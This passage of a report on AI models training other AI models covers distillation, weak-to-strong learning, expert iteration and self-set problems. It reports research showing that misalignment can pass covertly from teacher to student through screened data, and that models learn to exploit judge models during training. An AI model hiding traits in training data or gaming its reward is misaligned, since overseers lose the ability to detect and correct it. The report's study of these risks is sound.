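The case for calling distillation transfer is that DeepSeek's students didn't extend what the best AI in the world could do, since anyone with access to them could also use their teacher and get better answers. The transfer is also often incomplete. In *CompoDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested existing ways of distilling models that work with both images and text. The students improved at recognising objects, but on questions about how the objects relate to one another, they did no better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

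A regulator may also care about how much work a given set of chips can do, not only about the best single answer a model can produce. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its 32-billion-weight student needs almost as much arithmetic per token. That student's weights take up only about a twentieth of the memory, though. The 7-billion-weight student needs even less memory and about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. For work that divides into many separate tasks, such as writing or grading thousands of training problems, the owner of the chips could run far more copies of a small student than of its teacher.

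Running more copies of a student doesn't always make up for its lower ability. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME when DeepSeek took its most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. That beat the teacher's 79.8% on a single attempt, but it took about 12 times as much computation, assuming equally long answers. The teacher reached 86.7% with the same kind of vote. The student's advantage is greatest on tasks it can already do reliably, where using the teacher would mean paying for ability the task doesn't need.

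Distillation can also give a developer a capability it lacked. A company that has the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model but nothing like DeepSeek-R1 might reach 47% or 50% on AIME by running reinforcement learning itself. By fine-tuning on R1's solutions, it could reach 72.6%. DeepSeek spent only about 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000 at its assumed rental price, on creating its fine-tuning data. Distillation would sharply raise the company's own capability without raising the best capability in the world. This kind of gain is why US officials complain about Chinese companies distilling American models.

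Whether this counts as AI improving AI therefore depends on what the rule is for. If it is meant to keep the most capable model from becoming more capable, compression is mostly harmless. If it is meant to limit how many developers have dangerous capabilities, or how much AI labour is available for research, compression could matter a great deal. Busbridge and colleagues warn that small, capable models reduce the resources bad actors need, for instance to produce large-scale targeted misinformation.

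### What a student learns besides skill

A student trained to match its teacher learns the teacher's habits along with its skills. In an experiment by the research organisation LMSYS (2026), a student picked up its teacher's shorter style of reasoning without any reward for doing so, and maintained its performance on the tasks. The developers wanted that habit, but Busbridge and colleagues point out that students also pick up unwanted ones, and will inherit their teacher's biases even if the text used for distillation is unbiased.

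A teacher model can pass some traits to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered its output to leave only numbers, then trained a student on it. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The researchers found the same effect with computer code and written reasoning. A teacher that they had deliberately made misaligned also passed on some of its misalignment through numbers.

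The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When Cloud and colleagues paired teachers and students with different base models, the trait generally did not transfer. Their mathematical explanation assumes that the two models start with identical weights and that the teacher then changes slightly to acquire a trait. If the student takes a small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights cannot move away from the teacher's and will usually move closer. The trait can transfer because it is part of the difference between the two sets of weights.

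Filtering is a weak defence against this, because the individual numbers contain nothing for a filter to catch. The problem also extends beyond owls and numbers. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Developers can use the shared-base condition to help judge the risk. If it holds for models as large as Nemotron 3.5 Super, any hidden traits in Super are much more likely to have come from the specialist teachers made from Super than from Kimi K3, which has a different base model. Kimi K3 could still have passed on any habit that was visible in its solutions.

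## Can a student model surpass its teacher?

Student models have scored higher than their teachers at recognising images, playing chess, solving mathematics problems and completing simulated household tasks. This can happen because students seldom learn only from their teacher's outputs. A student may have more capacity than its teacher or see more data. It may learn from many teachers whose mistakes cancel out, or receive only the teacher's better answers. It may also start out better than the teacher at part of the task.

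Experiments between 2018 and 2024 tested these causes more or less separately. The 2026 results combine several of them, which makes it harder to tell how much the teacher contributed.

### More capacity or more data

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Training with Noisy Student*, began with an image classifier of 66 million weights that correctly labelled 85.0% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This teacher labelled 300 million more images, and a student with 480 million weights trained on them and on ImageNet's correctly labelled images. The researchers distorted the student's images and randomly switched off parts of its network, so it had to reproduce the teacher's labels under harder conditions than the teacher had faced. The student scored 87.6%. It then became the teacher for a new model of the same size, and after a third round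 accuracy reached 88.4%.

A model of the larger size scored 85.5% when it trained on ImageNet alone, so size accounts for only 0.5 of the 3.4 points. The rest came from the extra images and the way the student trained on them. Nobody had labelled those images by hand, but they were real photographs with information that the first teacher had never seen.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the student a much larger head start. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a far stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the student with a ceiling, which is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels:

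performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 10 of the 25 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 40% of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

On a set of language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about 25% of the gap. The researchers then added a term to the loss that let the student keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the teacher's labels, and the figure rose to nearly 80%. The student recovered much less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

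GPT-4 surpassed its weak teacher because it was the better model before the experiment began. It had acquired most of its ability at these tasks in pretraining, and it learned from the teacher's labels mainly which task to perform.

A student model can improve by learning from a weaker teacher. In Lu and Liu's pretraining experiments, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained without a teacher scored 40.1% on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A teacher with 0.7 billion weights, trained on less text, scored 37.8%. The larger model's results improved by 1.3% when it learned partly from the smaller one. The teacher's probabilities accounted for only a fifth of the training loss, and real text accounted for the rest.

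Two methods from July 2026 avoid pulling a strong student down to a weak teacher's level. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* passes on the change that reinforcement learning made to a small model, instead of the small model's final behaviour. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* likewise takes the difference between a better and a worse weak model and applies it to the larger student's base model. For example, if reinforcement learning has made a small model three times as likely to check its result, the larger student can learn to check more often too, without adopting the small model's weaker algebra.

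### Teachers and students of equal size

A student can surpass its teacher without having more capacity. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a new network of the same design on the same images, using the first network's probabilities as targets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the students' test error rates were typically about one percentage point lower than their teachers'. Students still improved when the researchers shuffled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong categories, so part of the benefit came from the teacher's confidence about each image rather than from information about which categories look alike.

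Lu and Liu found a similar effect in language models. Their teacher and student each had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 50 billion tokens, and they differed only in their random seed. The student predicted unfamiliar kinds of text 3.5% better than an identical model without a teacher. It scored 1.5% higher on the knowledge and reasoning tests, a gain of roughly 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

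### Averaging out mistakes

A student can also surpass a group of teachers by learning what most of them would do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model with 50 million weights on online games between people rated 1000 or lower. When the model always chose its most probable move, it played at a rating of about 1500. The teachers were human, so this is not AI improving AI, but the mechanism works equally well with AI teachers.

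Suppose three chess players each find the best move 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. At least two of them find it with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, so the majority is right more often than any single player, even though no player has improved.

Training the chess model on many players' games has much the same effect as having the players vote on each move. If 40% of players choose the best move in a position and the other 60% split equally among three bad ones, the model learns probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. Sampling from these gives the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature favors the most probable move, so the model plays the best move 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at 0.1.

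The method fails when the players share a mistake. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the model learns to fall into it too, and a lower temperature makes it do so almost every time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not clearly surpass them, which they attributed to less diverse data.

One AI teacher can also provide this kind of variety, because its answers to the same question differ between attempts. A student that learns the most common answer may then beat the teacher's average attempt. But the developer could get the same benefit by taking a vote among the teacher's own answers, so such a student has only surpassed a teacher that answers each question once.

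### Choosing what the student sees

Microsoft released phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, in December 2024. It learned largely from synthetic data that its developers had filtered. Its main teacher was GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. *Phi-4 Technical Report*, by Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, shows phi-4 outscoring GPT-4o on a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%) and a set of competition mathematics problems (80.4% to 74.6%).

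Synthetic text made up about 40% of phi-4's pretraining mixture, and the rest included web pages, books and code. The developers based many of the synthetic exercises on human-written passages. They tested generated code by running it and compared several answers to each generated question to discard questions that were too easy or too ambiguous. Phi-4 therefore learned from selected GPT-4o output, combined with human knowledge and the results of outside checks.

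The gain was limited to certain skills. On a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o 39.4%. Phi-4 was also much worse at following detailed instructions. Well-chosen exercises can make a small model better at reasoning, but they leave out most of the facts that a large model has learned.

### On-policy distillation in 2026

More recent student models have surpassed their teachers through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. The table gives average scores as percentages. The last column shows whether the distillation itself used a signal for correct answers or completed tasks.

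| Study | Teacher and student | Tests | Teacher's score | Student's score | Success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 30 billion weights, 8 billion | Six sets of mathematics problems | 73.8 | 76.1 | No |
| Zhong and colleagues, ordinary method | Gemma 31B, Gemma E4B | Household tasks | 68.9 | 73.7, after a peak of 82.8 | No |
| Zhong and colleagues, modified method | Gemma 31B, Gemma E4B | Household tasks | 68.9 | 88.9 | Yes |
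| Yang and colleagues | 4 billion, 4 billion | Four mathematics competitions | 46.0 | 48.0 | Only in making the teacher |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 billion, 1.7 billion | Five sets of mathematics problems | 34.1 | 35.0 | Yes |

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, started from a weakness of the ordinary method: it changes the student most where student and teacher disagree most, even though much of that disagreement is about style. In 8,192 answers from a 1.7-billion-weight student, the average disagreement was 3.5 times larger at stylistic tokens, such as those in headings and connecting phrases, than at mathematical ones.

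The method sets the size of each change using a different comparison, between the student and the pretrained base model it was built from. If earlier post-training made a token more probable, the new training raises its probability further, provided that the teacher's score also favors that token. The teacher's score therefore determines which of the student's earlier changes the new training extends.

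With this method, the 8-billion-weight student rose from 37.0% to 76.1%, while ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher reached 65.7%. The student beat its teacher on four of the six sets and lost on two. However, the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so the student takes less memory but needs more than twice as much arithmetic per token. The result is therefore not simply a case of a weaker model beating a stronger one.

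The experiments in *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) involve a different mechanism. Models had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating an apple and putting it on a side table. The teacher, Gemma 31B, completed 68.9% of the test tasks without any training on them. The smaller Gemma E4B began at 16.5%, rose to 82.8% during ordinary distillation, then fell back to 73.7% as training continued.

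The researchers explain the rise and fall with a simplified task that requires two correct decisions. The teacher makes each correctly 83% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.83 × 0.83, or about 69%, of attempts. The student makes one decision correctly 99% of the time but the other only 10% of the time, so it succeeds in about 10% of attempts. If distillation quickly raises the weak decision to 83% and leaves the strong one alone, the student succeeds in 0.99 × 0.83, or about 82%, of attempts. Further imitation gradually lowers the strong decision to 83% as well, and the student loses its advantage. In this model, a student that is no better than its teacher at either decision can never overtake it.

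The real training runs fit this account. In the apple task, the probability that a Qwen student would go to the microwave rose from less than one in 10,000 to 0.87 after 15 updates. Such a large rise is possible because Zhong and colleagues used a version of the loss that changes a token's raw score by the gap between the two models' probabilities. A student can therefore learn an action that it almost never tries. The same loss also makes successful actions less likely if the teacher gives them a low probability. Soon after the Qwen student's peak, the average probability of such actions fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates.

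Students sometimes surpass teachers of their own size by continuing in the direction the teacher has taken. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, first made a mathematics teacher by applying reinforcement learning to a 4-billion-weight model, with a reward for correct answers. They then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the original model, with this target:

ln p = ln p_T + (λ − 1)(ln p_T − ln p₀)

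Here p_T is the teacher's probability for a response, p₀ is the original model's, and p is the student's target before the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The student matches the teacher when λ = 1 and exaggerates the changes made by reinforcement learning when λ is above 1. Suppose there are two possible responses, and training has raised the probability of the better one from 0.20 to 0.40. With λ = 1.25, the student's target for it is about 0.46.

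This student averaged 48.0%, against 46.0% for the teacher and 46.5% for a student trained to match the teacher exactly. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher to only 46.9%, so stopping the teacher's training too early does not fully explain the student's lead. With stronger exaggeration, at λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall.

Yang and colleagues also made a second teacher for programming, and distilled both teachers into one student. The student averaged 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming, while the specialist teachers scored 46.0% and 61.2%. A developer can thus get one model that is slightly better than each specialist teacher in its own subject.

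### How far the gains depend on a reward for correct answers

In one experiment, a student surpassed its teacher only with the added reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, used a 4-billion-weight teacher to train a 1.7-billion-weight student on mathematics problems with known answers. Ordinary distillation raised the student's score from 22.6% to 25.3%. With the reward, the same student reached 35.0%, above its teacher's 34.1%.

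The student learns only from the teacher's scores, but the method uses correct answers to decide how much weight to give the score at each token. It estimates how much moving towards the teacher at that token would raise or lower the student's chance of a correct answer. The token's weight is then 1 + λc, where c is this estimate relative to its typical size and λ sets how strongly the estimates count. With λ = 0.4, a token with c = 2 gets a weight of 1.8, and one with c = −2 gets 0.2.

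Adding a reward does not automatically help. When Wang and colleagues added ordinary reinforcement learning to distillation, the student reached only 25.6%. Their own method produced a student that passed the teacher at only one of the five values of λ they tried, 0.4. The other values gave between 27.8% and 33.1%. The researchers also picked the best checkpoint of each run by its scores on the test problems, which makes a small lead like this one more likely.

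On the household tasks, students passed their teachers without any reward, but a success signal made the lead larger and longer-lasting. Zhong and colleagues modified the method to stop the teacher from lowering the probability of any action that had been part of a successful attempt. The Gemma student then finished at 88.9%, well above its earlier peak. Across two pairs of models and three kinds of task, including online shopping and science experiments, students trained with the modified method beat the teacher in all six cases, by between 0.6 and 20 points. Those trained with the ordinary method beat the teacher in four cases and finished behind it in the other two.

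The student might have surpassed its teacher with the success signal alone. For the Qwen pair, the teacher averaged 52.2% over the three kinds of task, and the student trained with the modified method averaged 65.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same signal and no teacher averaged about 60%, which is 8 points above the teacher. Most of the student's 13.5-point lead was therefore available without distillation.

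Fang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a student surpassing its teacher without a reward. Their distillation gave the student no signal of whether an answer was correct. The distillation by Yang and colleagues also lacked this signal, but their teacher had already been trained with a reward for correct answers, and the student's target exaggerated what the teacher had learned.

A student can therefore surpass its teacher without an added reward for correct answers. But without that reward, the lasting leads over larger teachers are modest. Fang's 8-billion-weight student led by 2.3 points, and students trained with the ordinary method of Zhong and colleagues led by 0.7 to 4.8 points in the four cases where they finished ahead.

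### How much comes from the teacher?

These successes are limited to mathematics, programming and simulated tasks, where a program can easily check whether the model succeeded, and in most pairings in the same studies the teacher still finished ahead. In four of the five pairs Fang and colleagues tested, the student finished between 3 and 21 points behind. The *Dr. OPD* student that passed its teacher in mathematics still scored lower in programming, at 48.4% against 52.7%. When Yang and colleagues used a teacher with 30 billion weights, their 4-billion-weight student scored 45.3% and the teacher 59.7%.

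Some of the improvement may not need a teacher. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter student write answers to mathematics problems, then lowered the probability of the 20% of its tokens that it considered least likely. The reduction was stronger where the student was more uncertain. The student received no teacher's scores, correct answers or rewards, yet its average score on three competitions rose from 9.6% to 35.8%. On-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher reached 22.2%.

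In that comparison, the 4-billion-weight teacher's scores favoured 41% of the incorrect answers that Ding and Zhang examined and disfavoured 20% of the correct ones. Students trained only on answers with such misleading scores still improved about as much as usual. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a related result: a teacher with extra post-training helped its students even on problems it could not solve. A teacher made with the student's own recipe did not help, even on problems it could always solve. These students were therefore not mainly learning the teacher's correct answers.

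Removing the teacher is harmless only if something else keeps training stable. When Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's filter from their own method, the student's answers shrank to between 5 and 13 tokens, and it scored zero on all six sets of problems.

The students also had abilities that didn't show in the initial tests. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they answer, and the mathematics experiments with Qwen3 students started with this mode off. The student that Ding and Zhang trained without a teacher averaged 35.8%, about the same as the 35.2% that the original model averaged with thinking mode on. The original model could already reason at length, and the training seems to have taught it to do so without being told to.

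The student that beat its 30-billion-weight teacher may also have been recovering an existing skill, which could account for most of the 39-point rise in its average score. After distillation it scored 80.4% on AIME 2024 and 69.0% on AIME 2025, but the original 8-billion-weight model scores about 76% and 67% with thinking mode on, under slightly different test conditions. Alibaba's Qwen team had also built the original model by distilling much larger ones, so the student had already benefited from teachers stronger than the one it surpassed.

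Thinking mode matters even more for the result in *Dr. OPD*, because the teacher's scores there match those of the same model with the mode off. On AIME 2024, the teacher scored 22.5% and its student 25.6%. The student surpassed its teacher only under a restriction that kept both models far below their best. With thinking mode on, the teacher scores about 74%, and the model the student was trained from scores about 47%.

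## Can a model improve by training on its own checked answers?

A model can improve by training on its own answers if something reliable separates the good answers from the bad. The teacher and the student are then the same model at different times. Researchers call this loop expert iteration, and it has five steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each problem.
2. A verifier or a search procedure identifies the better attempts.
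3. The developers keep those and discard the rest.
4. They train the model on what they kept.
5. The new model makes the next set of attempts, and the loop repeats.

In board games, this loop has taken programs from random play to superhuman strength. In language models, it has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, but these gains often level off, and sometimes reverse, when the model keeps training on the same problems.

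### Learning from search in board games

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The "expert" was a tree search, a program that plays out thousands of continuations from a position, trying the more successful moves more often. The "apprentice" was a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead.

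In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, and the search chose moves in those positions. The researchers then trained a new apprentice to predict the search's choices. The new apprentice guided the next search towards promising moves, which made the search stronger too.

An early apprentice trained to copy an unguided search played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When that apprentice guided the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided version. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side.

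DeepMind developed the same idea independently and generalised it in AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero's network gives a probability pₐ for every legal move a, and a value v that predicts the result of the game. Before each move, a search runs 800 simulations, and πₐ is the probability it assigns to move a, based on how many simulations tried that move. Training reduces the loss

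l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), θ is the network's weights and c is a constant that discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives a good move a probability of 0.10, but the search spends 480 of its 800 simulations on it. The target for that move is then 0.60, so training raises the network's probability. The next search starts with this better first guess and can spend more of its effort further ahead.

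AlphaZero started from random play and used no human games. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised chips generating its games. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72.

The loop has two advantages in board games. Search reliably makes the network play better, which is why *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls it a "policy improvement operator". The rules also determine the winner without error, for as many games as the computers can play. The researchers who brought the loop to language models mostly replaced search with repeated sampling and the game's rules with problems whose answers they already knew.

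### Justifying a known answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. The researchers had thousands of questions with correct answers but very few worked solutions, so they put about ten worked solutions in the prompt as examples. GPT-J then wrote its reasoning and an answer for each training question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it and used the new model to generate reasoning in the next round.

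This loop eventually stalls because questions that the model always gets wrong add nothing to the training data. For each question the model missed, the researchers therefore showed it the correct answer and asked for a justification. For example, if the model had said that 360 has 6 divisors, the new prompt would mark 24 as correct, and the model might then derive 24 from the prime factors of 360. If the justification ended in the right answer, the researchers kept it and removed the hint from the question, so the model trained as if it had solved the problem unaided.

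Without a hint, the model draws its reasoning r from p(r | x), where x is the question. With the correct answer y as a hint, it draws from p(r | x, y). Reasoning that leads to y can be much more probable under the second distribution, so the model finds it in fewer attempts.

The table gives GPT-J's accuracy, in per cent, on a test of common sense and a test of grade-school mathematics.

| Method | Common sense | Mathematics |
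|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without the hint | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with the hint | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On the common-sense questions, STaR almost matched a version of GPT-3 with about 30 times as many weights, which scored 73.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. The hint added 3.7 points there but only 0.6 in mathematics, where just 0.5% of the training questions entered the data through a justification. The hint was more useful for adding long numbers, because it let the model learn sums of several lengths at once instead of generally having to master one length before making progress on the next. With the hint, overall accuracy on these sums reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

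STaR checks only the final answer, so it can accept bad reasoning. The common-sense questions have five options, so a random guess is right about 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found justifications that merely asserted that the chosen answer fitted the question. The reasoning still seemed to improve overall. When the model had answered correctly both before and after training, people were 30% more likely to rank its later explanation higher. The model also needs some initial ability for the method to work. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not improve this way even on arithmetic.

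### What happens over repeated rounds

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a simpler loop, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They left out the hint because in their early tests it had produced too many solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning. For each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, the model wrote 32 solutions, and the researchers kept up to 10 that reached the known answer. For each of 2,342 programming problems, it wrote 64 programs, and the researchers used test cases to identify the correct ones.

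Apart from the limit of 10, keeping only correct solutions gives the model a new target,

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) × p(y | x),

where p is the model's current probability of writing solution y to problem x, and r is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. Suppose the model writes correct solution A 20% of the time, correct solution B 5% of the time and wrong solutions otherwise. The target is then 80% A and 20% B. A model that matched this target would always solve the problem, using only solutions that it could already write. It can make progress on problems it has always failed only if what it learns from A and B carries over to them.

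The larger PaLM 2 model improved by 6.3 points on the mathematics test. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score was 41.0% after the second and 41.9% after the third. In programming, the second round lowered the models' scores on both the main test and a separate one. Performance on the training problems kept rising in both subjects, so Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, where models learn the particular training problems instead of the general skill.

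Repeating the loop was still better than collecting more data at the start. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3% in mathematics. But each further round on the same problems helps less. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has about a 28% chance of producing a correct solution in 32 attempts, and one that solves it once in a thousand has about a 3% chance. Problems the model already solves supply most of the data, and the hardest ones may never supply any.

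Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on human ones, even with the same 5,000 or so problems and one solution to each. The researchers suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would normally write. But the smaller PaLM 2 model improved more when trained on the larger one's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

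### Reinforcement learning from a base model

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a far larger gain for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400-step run produced about 5.3 million attempts. Unlike STaR and ReST-EM, this method also learns from wrong attempts.

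The reward came from fixed rules. One part depended on whether the answer matched the known answer or the program passed its tests, and the other on whether the model put its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a judge model for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

R1-Zero's average pass@1 on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the model's release, gives the pass@1 score as 71.0%, so DeepSeek seems to have revised the figure since. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, while the finished R1, whose training included reasoning examples that people had helped to edit, scored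 71.5%. R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

People still shaped what R1-Zero could learn. DeepSeek assembled tens of thousands of problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and excluded mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. After 8,200 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. R1-Zero's scores and answer lengths then jumped, so some of the improvement depended on that decision.

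### Letting the model set the problems

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own problems and tries to solve them. It proposes a short program and an input, and a code executor runs the program to find the output. The executor rejects programs that fail to run, do something unsafe or give different results on different runs. Since the executor produces the output, nobody has to supply an answer key.

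Hiding the output, the input or the program creates a different kind of problem. Suppose the model writes a program that counts a number's divisors, then proposes the input 360, for which the executor returns 24. In deduction, the model predicts 24 from the program and the input. In abduction, it finds an input for which the program returns 24. Since 420 is as good an answer as 360, the executor has to run the program to check the model's answer. In induction, the model sees several input-output pairs, such as (360, 24) and (12, 6), and has to write a program that turns each input into its output.

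How much a model learns from these problems depends on their difficulty. When training compares each reward with the group average, the mean difference is 2p(1 − p) for a problem with success rate p. This is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 0.1 for one it solves 95% of the time. A model that sets its own problems therefore has to keep making them harder as it improves.

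Later methods train the model to set its own problems. In R-Zero, one copy of a base model learns to set problems at the edge of another copy's ability. Agent0 extends this approach to tasks that require tools. Chen, Wang and Qu, who describe both, report that such methods work remarkably well when a program can check the answers.

### Do the gains continue?

The 2026 evidence suggests that gains do not continue automatically, even with a good check. In one study that Chen, Wang and Qu cite, pass@1 in programming rose and then collapsed in a single training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a real test of correctness. Constraints meant to keep the model close to its earlier version did not prevent the collapse. Another study found that when models set their own problems, training usually collapses unless developers control what enters the training data and tie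 the reward to something outside the model. The model that sets the problems also tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it rewards, which leaves the solver with little new to learn.

Some 2026 methods have developed STaR's hint into a form of on-policy distillation. One copy of the model sees a reference solution or a correction and teaches a copy that does not. This needs no second model, but the copy with the hint writes shorter and more direct text, so the student can learn that style instead of a skill. In models that reason at length, this method has disrupted the habits of checking and revising that it was meant to strengthen.

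*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of distillation over five rounds to train a food-delivery company's customer-service model, which has 31 billion weights. Confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% of inspected conversations, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, which the new model was to replace. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. Accuracy in simulated cases improved much less, from 93.0% to 94.1%, and remained below GPT-5.4's.

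This was only partly self-training. The model first learned from conversations produced by the system it was replacing. In each later round, an outside frontier model found its mistakes and wrote the corrections, and a person approved every release. Customers also kept supplying new situations, whereas ReST-EM reuses the same problems in every round. Jiang and colleagues show that improvement can last for several rounds, but not that a model could sustain it alone.

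### Self-improvement or ordinary training?

The methods differ in how much they leave to the model. In the table, people or outside software supplied everything except the last column and any positions or problems marked as the model's own.

| Method | Problems | Check | Stopping rule | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | Positions from the model's own games | Tree search and the rules | Researchers' choice | Moves, and guidance for the search |
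| AlphaZero | Positions from the model's own games | Tree search and the rules | 700,000 training steps | Moves, and guidance for the search |
| STaR | Questions with answers | Match with the answer | When scores stop rising | Reasoning and justifications |
| ReST-EM | Problems with answers or tests | Match with the answer, or tests | Researchers' choice of rounds | Solutions |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Problems with answers or tests | Fixed rules | 10,400 training steps | Attempts |
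| Absolute Zero | The model's own, in three set formats | Code executor | Fixed number of rounds | Problems and attempts |
| CARE | Customers' requests | Outside frontier model and simulation | Human approval of each release | Conversations, and teaching with a hint |

The argument for calling this self-improvement is that the model writes the material it learns from, and no stronger model is needed. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* sorts methods by whether each change comes from the system, a separate teacher or both. It classifies a method as a self-update when a model generates the material for its own fine-tuning, which is how STaR and ReST-EM work. The model's contribution is also substantial, because an answer key for the divisor problem contains only the number 24 and the model has to supply the derivation.

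On the other reading, this is ordinary training, because the check determines what the model learns. If the answer key wrongly gave 6 as the number of divisors, the same loop would train the model to multiply the exponents. The model does not choose which solutions are kept, and its developers choose the check, the training method and usually the problems. STaR is mathematically close to standard reinforcement learning, and few people would describe every use of reinforcement learning as a system improving itself.

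Checking solutions against an answer key sets the direction of learning, but it also matters which model wrote them. The smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, even though both were checked against the same answers.

It is also hard to show that no stronger model is involved. DeepSeek reports that the web pages used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models. It did not add these answers deliberately, but R1-Zero may have learned from them before its reinforcement learning began. There is a separate dispute about how much of R1-Zero's later gain was new ability and how much the base model already had.

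R1-Zero's training is the easiest to call ordinary, because DeepSeek supplied the problems and the method for checking answers. Absolute Zero's is the hardest, because the model chooses what to practise and people provide only the formats, the code executor and the length of the run. A rule that exempted training whenever a program checks the answers would exempt both.

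## Do the gains come from outside checks or from model judgement?

Outside checks and model judgement can both improve a model, but outside checks, such as known answers, unit tests and the rules of a game, have produced larger and longer-lasting gains. A model that judges its own answers usually improves a little for two or three rounds and then stalls. In either case the model writes the training text itself, so anything new has to come from choosing which answers to keep.

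### What a filter adds

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts. If it trains on all of those attempts, 30% of the training answers are right, which matches the probabilities it already has, so on average it learns nothing.

Now suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If 30 of 100 attempts are right, it accepts 27 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so 56% of the accepted answers are right. A student that learns to reproduce this set will be right 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the original attempts, even though the judge accepted many wrong answers.

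The calculation is simpler in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The judge accepts right answers at three times the rate of wrong ones (0.9/0.3), so it multiplies the odds by three, from 3:7 to 9:7. A judge raises the odds whenever it accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if it can't solve the problem itself.

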